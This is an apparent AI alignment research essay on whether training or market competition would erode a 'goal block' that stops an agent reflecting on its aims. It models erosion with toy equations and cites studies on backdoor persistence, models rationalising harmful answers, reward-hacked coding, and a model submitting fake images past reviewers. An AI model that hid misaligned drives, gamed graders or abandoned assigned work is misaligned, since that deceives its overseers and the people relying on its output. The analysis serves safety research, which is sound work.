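But a goal block also has to stop a way of thinking, and the battery agent uses that same way of thinking whenever it evaluates whether to abandon the old test records. In this respect the block is more like training on short refusals, which taught the model to cut its reasoning short even on problems unrelated to harm. This is probably the most informative comparison for a goal block, but it may exaggerate the capability loss, because Huang and colleagues used a crude method on a few open models and a developer with more time could do better.

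Judging by the political questions, a goal block that spread in the same way would leave the agent about as good at fixing bugs and fitting models, but worse at level 4, where it has to ask what the company really wants. A block could also do milder damage when it activates without stopping the work. Booz Allen describes a case in which the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 reasoned about whether a military programming task broke its rules, went ahead, and wrote code with more flaws than usual, including references to six software packages that didn't exist. This is a single example, and the task itself may have been harder.

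The style of training could matter as much as the subject. The easiest way to train a goal block is to collect moments when a model starts to question its goals and replace what follows with a stock sentence and a return to work. Those examples would look much like the short refusals. A more careful developer would write long examples in the model's own style, in which the agent leaves the level-5 question alone but thoroughly reviews everything below it. The result for DeepSeek32B suggests that this might lower scores on exam questions by only about a point, but in that case the training prevented only about a sixth of the harmful answers.

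## Would training remove a block that costs capability?

Most of those studies measured a block soon after developers trained it in. A model may then go through much more reinforcement learning on coding, research and other tasks, which could weaken a block that makes it worse at them. But reinforcement learning responds to lost reward, and a block can reduce a model's abilities without lowering its scores on the training tasks. The model also has to reflect on its goals at least occasionally during training, or the algorithm has no reflective attempts to compare with the blocked ones. Nobody appears to have tested this on a goal block, so the evidence comes from simple models and other trained habits.

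### How fast lost reward could weaken a block

An invented example gives a rough idea of how fast training might remove a goal block. Suppose the block matters in a share p of training episodes, where an episode is one attempt at one task, and lowers the agent's chance of success in those episodes by d. The average chance of success across all episodes then falls by p × d. For the battery agent, the block could matter in episodes where its drive toward tidy results spoils an analysis and where it would notice this if it examined its drives.

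Let b be the probability that the agent blocks reflection when an occasion for it arises. The odds of blocking are b/(1 − b), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If each behaviour spreads at a rate equal to its average score, the log-odds of blocking fall by p × d per unit of training. Going from 99% to 1% means going from about 4.6 to −4.6, a drop of 9.2, so it takes

9.2 / (p × d) units.

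If p is 10% and d is 0.2, the average loss is 0.02 and the block almost disappears after 460 units. If p is 0.1%, this takes 46,000 units. The length of a unit is arbitrary because it depends on the algorithm's step size. But the second block lasts 100 times as long as the first, even though both do the same damage whenever they matter.

Gillen's argument that research trains an agent to fill gaps in its knowledge depends partly on this kind of pressure. In MacDermott's summary, a planner that uses only part of what it knows is easy to improve by letting it use more, so training won't select it. Gillen accepts that a gap might remain for some strange subset of goals or contexts. The argument is convincing for gaps that lower the agent's scores on many tasks, but much less so for a gap that matters in one episode out of 1,000.

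### Training needs examples of reflection

The calculation above is optimistic about how quickly a block would erode, because it lets reflection spread at the same rate however rarely the agent tries it. Reinforcement learning on a language model scores what the model actually does. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each behaviour according to the rewards that follow it, the log-odds of blocking fall at the rate

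b(1 − b) × p × d.

When b is 99%, this is about a hundredth of the earlier rate. The table compares how long the block takes to go from 99% to 1% in the two versions, with d = 0.2:

| Episodes where the block matters (p) | Average loss per episode | Units if rarity makes no difference | Units with the simplest policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 460 | 10,800 |
| 1% | 0.002 | 4,600 | 108,000 |
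| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 46,000 | 1,080,000 |

A stricter block makes the difference far larger. If the agent starts by blocking reflection 99.99% of the time and p is 10%, erosion takes about 690 units in the optimistic version and about 500,000 in the other. Real algorithms probably fall in between, because many amplify the signal from rare successes. But they can only amplify successes that occur. If an agent makes eight attempts at each task and blocks reflection 99% of the time, only about 8% of the groups of eight will contain a reflective attempt.

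In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) show how much a model's habits before reinforcement learning can affect its improvement. They gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were bad at the game at first, but after training Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and abandoned failing approaches fairly often, while Llama seldom did.

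The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. It did equally well when all the examples ended in wrong answers, so the improvement came from the habits. Fine-tuning on examples with an empty chain of thought didn't help Llama, and it made Qwen stop using the habits it had started with. Training a goal block on examples without any value-reflection could likewise remove the attempts at reflection that later training might have rewarded.

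Reflective attempts might also arise if a habit rewarded at lower levels of the planning stack spreads upward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit spreading in this way. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As the mentions increased during training with the personality, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it, although they weren't rewarded there.

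If stepping back spreads as easily as a verbal tic, then rewarding the battery agent for abandoning bad methods could also make it more likely to question its ultimate aims, as the stepping-back argument predicts. That would weaken a block even if the block never reduced the agent's reward. However, a developer might keep penalising reflection at level 5 while rewarding it at lower levels.

### When reflection costs reward

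Training can also strengthen a block. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd describes pressure in both directions. Penalizing an agent for switching goals halfway through a task indirectly discourages it from thinking about changing its goals. But on complex tasks, an agent gets more reward if it moves between goals and subgoals at the right moments and thinks carefully about what the user meant. The overall effect depends on how often each pressure applies, which depends on where the agent's chains of thought tend to lead, and Herd considers it difficult to predict.

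A second invented example shows how training can favour the block even when reflection makes the agent much better at the tasks it completes. Suppose an agent that never reflects succeeds in 60% of the episodes where the block matters. Reflection raises this to 80% if the agent keeps working on the task. In 30% of all these episodes, however, reflection leads the agent to conclude that it has no reason to do the task, so it stops and scores nothing. Its overall success rate is then 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, which is lower than the 60% it achieves without reflecting.

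More generally, if s is the success rate with the block, g the gain from reflection and a the share of tasks the agent abandons, reflection increases reward only if

(1 − a)(s + g) > s.

With a gain of 0.2 and an abandonment rate of 30%, reflection raises the success rate only if s, the blocked agent's success rate, is below about 47%. If s is 30%, reflection would raise the success rate to 35%. Training on hard tasks is therefore more likely to erode the block, because an agent that will probably fail anyway loses little reward by abandoning the task.

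The agent would earn the most reward by reflecting and then finishing the task every time, and training might teach it to do so. It loses reward whenever it abandons a task, and in the example with a 60% success rate, reflection raises its average reward once it abandons fewer than a quarter of the tasks. But the agent can learn this only from episodes in which it reflects. If the block strengthens early on, the agent gets almost no practice at returning to work after reflecting, so reflecting continues to seem worse than not reflecting. Two developers using the same tasks could therefore get opposite results, depending on how often their models reflected at the start and what the models concluded.

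An agent that learns to return to work may have found a good reason to do so, or it may just have learned which conclusion earns reward. Herd points out that training on many different tasks makes an agent persistent for the length of a task, whatever the goal is. Such training doesn't ensure that the agent's underlying goals are good.

### Erosion and narrowing

The pressures above could lead to four outcomes:

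| Outcome | When it is likely | What the agent does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The block erodes | Reflection often increases reward, and the agent sometimes tries it | Examines its goals when that helps |
| The block narrows | The block lowers reward in a recognisable kind of situation | Examines its goals in those situations only |
| Other skills compensate | The agent can recover the lost reward in another way | Avoids reflection and works around the gap |
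| The block persists | Training tasks rarely make reflection useful | Avoids reflection as before |

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when later training rewards the opposite of an earlier lesson. They taught gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution that told it to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests phrased as mathematics problems. Without the constitution, the model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. With it, the rate reached 60% in the same number of steps, and after 120 steps it was nearly as high as without the constitution.

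The erosion was quick even though the models with the constitution had given few or no harmful answers to such requests beforehand. So a habit can disappear soon after training starts to reward its opposite, even if the model seldom shows the opposite at first. But the researchers call their training "very contrived", because half of each batch consisted of requests phrased as mathematics. This corresponds to an extremely large p in the invented example. A goal block that mattered in half of all episodes would face a similar risk of erosion, but ordinary coding tasks seem unlikely to trigger it that often.

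The models also seemed to retain the rule against harm while breaking it. Before 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that their rules did not cover the request, for instance because it involved "just a small weapon". For the model without the constitution, the figure was only 34%. In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The models with the constitution learned to cheat on code, but on unrelated written tasks they cheated only about half as often as the model without it.

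A goal block could acquire exceptions in the same way. If the battery agent kept losing reward because it never considered what its choices had in common, it might start to treat that question as ordinary quality control while still avoiding other questions about its aims. It would then regain most of the lost capability and keep the parts of the block that didn't reduce its reward in training. But the exceptions might extend further than the developer wants, because an agent can present almost any question about its aims as a question about what the company needs.

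The study also shows that lost reward does not explain every change. None of the later training penalised the model's preference for America or for certain cheeses. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often eroded, even when the researchers continued to reward the constitution. Reinforcement learning evidently changes some habits as a side effect, so a goal block could disappear without ever having lowered the model's scores.

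### When other skills compensate

An agent that can't reflect may find another way to get the same reward. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, studied an example of this with very small models. They trained some models on complete records of a search, including its wrong turns, and others only on correct solutions. The second group didn't learn to backtrack, so the researchers gave it several separate attempts at each puzzle and counted a success if any attempt was right.

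With the same total computation, the models without backtracking did better at Countdown and worse at hard Sudoku. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers has only 1,152 possible search paths, so several fresh attempts have a good chance of finding a solution. The models without backtracking also discovered more efficient strategies than the search that the backtracking models had copied. The Sudoku puzzles had only about 20 of their 81 cells filled in, which left far more possibilities and made it more valuable to be able to back out of a wrong guess.

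Compensation protects a block from erosion because it reduces the reward the agent loses to the block. If the agent can recover three quarters of its losses by trying again, d falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and the block lasts four times as long. The agent's scores then look almost normal, although it still can't do what the block prevents. Further training may expose the difference. When Qin and colleagues added reinforcement learning, the backtracking models improved consistently and found new search strategies. The models without backtracking became better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt but worse at finding a solution over many attempts.

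The method that compensated so well in Countdown would be much less useful to the battery agent. A Countdown solution is very easy to check, but the company may need a winter of tests to check an explanation of battery loss, and it can't run a 1,000-hour project dozens of times to see which attempt works. Review by another model or by the company's engineers would be a more realistic way to compensate. But if the agent gets that review only in training, it may learn to depend on help it won't have in deployment.

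### Habits that later training rarely tests

Many trained habits survive because later training puts little pressure on them to change. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied a habit whose trigger was absent from later training. Fine-tuning on examples reduced the habit's rate from 100% to 20% in one model and 7% in another, but the rates barely changed during the reinforcement learning that followed, ending at 20% and 8%. Fine-tuning may therefore be more likely than reinforcement learning to remove a dormant block on goal reflection.

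The evidence on broader traits is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The models behaved better, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether training would remove a block that interferes with later tasks.

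OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a harder test. The company trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that make good choices and another on the same number about AIs that make bad ones. It then trained both on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. OpenAI reports that the effects of the bad examples tended to disappear. By the end, the two models behaved about equally well as agents, as did a third model trained on neither set. It is unclear how much the later training removed, because training on documents about other AIs may never have created strong habits in the models' own work.

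Habits a model acquires through reinforcement learning may be more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to traits such as honesty, caution and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned the model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its behaviour on other tests deteriorated less than that of a model trained with the same amount of computation but not on those traits. The researchers can't yet explain the difference, and they tested harmful fine-tuning rather than long training for capability. Anthropic also acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not tested whether the gains from its automated alignment research would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

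The amount of initial training matters too, according to a mathematical model in *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) by Brennan, Lo and Zhao. Their agent tracks how often its environment has rewarded it for following a rule and for breaking the rule to complete a task. It then follows or breaks the rule in roughly those proportions. Suppose the agent has 1,000 experiences in favour of the rule and then trains only on tasks that reward breaking it. It needs another 1,000 experiences before it breaks the rule half the time, but on average it has already broken the rule once after about 45. With ten times as much initial training, these numbers rise to 10,000 and about 140. Extra initial training therefore delays the first violation much less than it delays the point where the agent breaks the rule half the time.

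The agent is idealised, and Brennan and colleagues tested the idea only in small neural networks. Their agent also learns from each reward even when it did not take the rewarded action, so its initial training is easier to reverse than that of an agent that learns only from its own attempts. But the gap between the first lapse and a full reversal matters for a goal block if, as Herd suggests, a single lapse might be enough.

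### Why training can miss the cost

A block that persists because it rarely lowers reward in training may still hurt performance substantially in deployment. Suppose each training task takes an hour, and the block matters in one task out of 1,000, where it lowers the chance of success by 20 percentage points. The average loss in training is 0.02 points, which no developer would notice. In a 1,000-hour project with the same independent risk each hour, the block has a 63% chance of mattering at least once. If that lowers the project's chance of success by the same 20 points, the average loss is about 13 points.

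The true loss could be higher, because an agent builds later work on its early mistakes. It could also be lower, because the risks may not be independent. If the same conflict between drives causes all the trouble, it may affect a few projects repeatedly and most not at all. In either case, short training tasks create much less pressure to remove the block than the eventual loss would justify. Longer tasks would narrow this gap, but each takes more time and computation, so a developer can run fewer. Similarly, in the earlier example of lost hours, a leak that could ruin a project barely changed the average.

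Reward can also be a misleading measure of the damage a block does. If the people or models that score the battery agent's reports prefer results that look finished, the agent's drive toward tidy results will increase its reward. Reflection that exposed this drive would lower the agent's scores. Training would therefore preserve both the drive and the block that hides it, and the company would discover the problem only when its batteries failed in the cold.

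A block can also hold throughout training and fail in deployment. The policy-gradient calculation supports Herd's point that training discourages an agent from changing its goals only about as much as the training tasks require. If reconsidering its goals lowers the agent's reward, reducing how often it does so from 1% of occasions to 0.1% takes about ten times as much training as reducing it from 10% to 1%. If some situation in deployment then multiplied the odds of reconsidering by 1,000, an agent that reconsidered its goals on 0.1% of occasions in training would do so about half the time.

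These may also be the situations where reflection is most useful, such as a project on which every ordinary approach has failed. Training tasks that the agent can usually solve will include few of them, so those tasks provide little evidence about how much the block would reduce capability in such situations or whether it would still prevent reflection.

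## Would competition between developers remove it?

Even if training leaves a goal block in place, competition may remove it, because developers choose which models to release and customers choose which to pay for. The outcome depends largely on the block's alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Loss of reasoning ability after safety training is one example. The tax is positive if the block makes an agent slower to notice its mistakes. If the block mainly stops the agent from wasting time or abandoning work, the tax is negative, and the developer has a commercial reason to keep it.

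### Selection without detection

Competition can weaken a block on reflection even if nobody knows the block exists. Suppose several developers sell agents that happen to differ in how readily they examine their own goals. If the more reflective agents finish more long projects, customers who compare results will buy more of them. Their developers will reuse the training methods, and competitors will copy them. The same thing can happen inside one company when a team trains several candidate models and releases the one that completes the most work.

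Developers are working hard to raise those rates. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives agents real freelance projects. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the benchmark's 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours, and together the projects are worth more than $144,000. Reviewers compare each result with a professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

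The best agent managed this on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% by July 2026, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores measure ability, not demand, but a developer probably wouldn't advertise them if customers didn't care about finished work. Customers also want more than they can get. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and none met its standard for an employee.

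The effect of a goal block on such a benchmark could be far too small to see. In the last section's invented example, the block had a one-in-1,000 chance of mattering in each hour of work, and lowered the chance of success by 20 percentage points when it did. On an 11.5-hour project, that is an average loss of 0.23 points. If p is the success rate and δ the gap between two models, the number of separate projects each model must attempt before the gap equals two standard errors is about

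8p(1 − p)/δ².

With p at 41%, this comes to about 370,000 projects per model. On 1,000-hour projects, the average loss is about 13 points, so about 120 projects per model would be enough. Competition would therefore put much more pressure on developers to remove the block once customers regularly assigned very long projects, although a customer with a single project would still see only one success or failure.

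Developers can also sell a workaround. According to 新智元, the agents in the July tests worked with a separate critic agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the client's brief and returned the work for repairs until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the benchmark, credits this arrangement with turning extra spending into better work. Like the outside checks discussed earlier, a critic could make up for some of the capability lost to a block, but it would be less likely to find a drive that distorts the work in ways the brief doesn't mention.

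### What customers don't want to pay for

Other incentives favour a block. An agent that considers its purpose uses time and tokens. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, and customers can pay twice as much to get tokens up to 2.5 times as fast, so some evidently care a lot about waiting time. Suppressing error-checking has already saved tokens in experiments, and Herd expects customers to be even less willing to pay for an agent's thoughts about its autonomy than for error-checking.

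An agent that questions its task is also a liability, since it might delay the work, argue with the client or stop. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd calls current language models "liquid", meaning that they take on whatever goals a user gives them. He suggests that reasoning about its goals might make a model "solid", with explicit beliefs about its priorities that it is less willing to change. That could be good or bad for safety, depending on the priorities. But a company that sells one model to millions of customers with different aims has an obvious reason to prefer a liquid one.

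Herd expects safeguards that monitor the chain of thought to have a low alignment tax, but doubts they would work permanently. The tax could be negative if customers dislike paying for reasoning about goals.

Invented numbers show how the length of the work could determine whether the block helps or hurts on balance. The table compares an 11.5-hour project worth $600, the average value in the Remote Labor Index, with a 1,000-hour project worth $100,000. The chance that the block matters is the same as before. Without the block, the agent writes 100,000 tokens an hour, uses 1% of them to reflect on its own goals, and abandons 0.5% of short projects and 5% of long ones because of what it concludes from that reflection.

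| Average per project | 11.5 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost because the agent can't examine its goals | $1.37 | $12,650 |
| Saved on tokens | $0.46 | $40 |
| Saved because the agent doesn't abandon the work | $3.00 | $5,000 |
| Alignment tax of the block | −$2.09 | $7,610 |

The block would make the developer money on short projects and lose it money on long ones. Token prices hardly affect either result. The rate at which reflective agents abandon their work has a much larger effect, and if it rose above about 13% on long projects, the block would be profitable there too.

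Developers may also weigh these problems unequally. If an agent stops halfway through a project and explains that it no longer sees the point, the customer complains and the developer knows exactly what to fix. But the customer may never find out that a drive toward tidy results made an analysis slightly worse. A developer who responds to complaints will therefore tend to strengthen a block, even where it does more harm than good.

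A goal block is further protected from competition because customers can reward only the quality they can recognise. The Center for AI Safety tested whether AI judges could replace the human reviewers for its benchmark. The judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could discover only by opening the 3D model itself. A customer who relied on such a judge could favour the battery agent's tidy reports, just as a training reward could.

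### What developers say they want

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly says it aims to build a goal block. Anthropic hopes that Claude can reach a "reflective equilibrium", in which it examines its core values carefully and endorses them. The company invites Claude to question anything in its constitution and wants to know if Claude comes to disagree. Its practical reason is that values imposed from outside are probably brittle, so they may fail under pressure or the model may rationalise them away.

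Anthropic also worries about leakage, though it uses different terms. Its example is a rule that Claude always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional subject. If Claude had to follow this rule even when doing so didn't help the person, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs, and act that way in other situations. A model that learned never to question its goals could draw an equally broad conclusion about itself.

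Anthropic does limit what Claude may do with its conclusions. The constitution includes a few hard constraints, such as never helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude may admit that it can't answer an argument for breaking one, but it should still refuse. Anthropic also wants Claude to support human oversight even if it rejects the reasons for doing so. In ordinary work, Claude should usually do what people expect of it, and should raise any concerns before starting a task instead of abandoning the task midway. It should not delay decisions to settle what "goodness" ultimately means.

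If this works, it would separate the benefit of reflection from most of its commercial risk. The battery agent could examine its drives, notice the one toward tidy results and correct for it, yet it would seldom abandon the project. In the example above, if the reflective agent never abandoned a project, the alignment tax of blocking reflection on long projects would rise from $7,610 to $12,610, so competition would favour the reflective agent more strongly. But asking a model to examine its values freely is in some tension with fixing part of the answer. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might ultimately disagree on ethical grounds with what the company asks of it.

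Anthropic also gave four of its models the full constitution and asked each one 25 times whether it endorsed the document. Claude Mythos Preview said yes in the first sentence every time. Opus 4.6 also endorsed it consistently, but only after working through tensions. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly endorsed it in 48% of its responses, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 16%. This suggests that Anthropic isn't trying to stop its models from discussing their values. However, a model's agreement is weak evidence that it really examined the document, because Anthropic uses the constitution in training. A model might also discuss its values when asked but never think about them during a long project.

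OpenAI puts more weight on understanding other people's aims. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and must remain faithful to human intent and oversight.

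Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that treats this partly as a question of capability. A model that only follows instructions literally will fail to use its abilities in cases nobody anticipated, where people need them most. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to point out what a user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. For the battery agent, this is good advice about level 4. The agent should ask whether the company needs an explanation or a remedy instead of choosing for it.

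Level 5 gets less emphasis, although the new Spec asks the model to report evidence of its own misalignment, which would be difficult without some self-examination. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's old version listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate risks, while the new one combines them as failures that originate with the model. He would have kept them separate. The distinction matters for a model blocked from reflecting on its goals, because reflection that checks for errors can catch an execution error but may never reveal a misaligned goal.

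OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach its models why the principles matter. Anthropic thinks explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training. A model that learns the reasons for its values has more to reflect on, so this kind of training seems to work against a block on reflecting on its goals.

These documents describe what the developers intend, but commercial pressure could still lead them to build something different. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Anthropic admits that its commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out in Claude. Its constitution covers only its general-access models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

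### Would a developer accept a known cost?

Developers sometimes give up a commercial advantage for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Anthropic intended to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

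The delay may be a smaller sacrifice than it sounds. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group's response, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

Between July and November 2026, the best reported score on the Remote Labor Index rose by about 25 points, or roughly six a month. At that rate, a goal block that lowered success on long projects by 13 points would set a developer back about two months, somewhat longer than Anthropic's delay. The comparison is crude, since the index has no 1,000-hour projects and better software around the models probably contributed to the rise. But it suggests that the delay from a block could be similar to one that at least one developer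 has accepted for safety.

Accepting a block would still be a different kind of decision from accepting a temporary delay, because a block might reduce the performance of every later model that has it. Anthropic also knew roughly what it was giving up by delaying, while a developer that has never measured a block's effects can't weigh the lost performance against the benefits.

A developer that delays can also make up some of the loss through a better reputation. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract talented recruits and other companies adopt the practices to compete for those recruits. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. This works for practices that outsiders can see and admire. A developer would probably gain less by announcing that it had trained its models not to examine their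 own goals, especially if its competitors were promising the opposite.

Amodei concedes that commercial competition can also produce a race to the bottom, and he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. If a law imposed the same safety measure on every developer, customers couldn't avoid its drawbacks by switching to a competitor, except perhaps to one in another country. Auditors would first need a reliable way to detect whether a model is blocked from reflecting on its goals, since a model that never mentions its goals may have examined them and found nothing to change.
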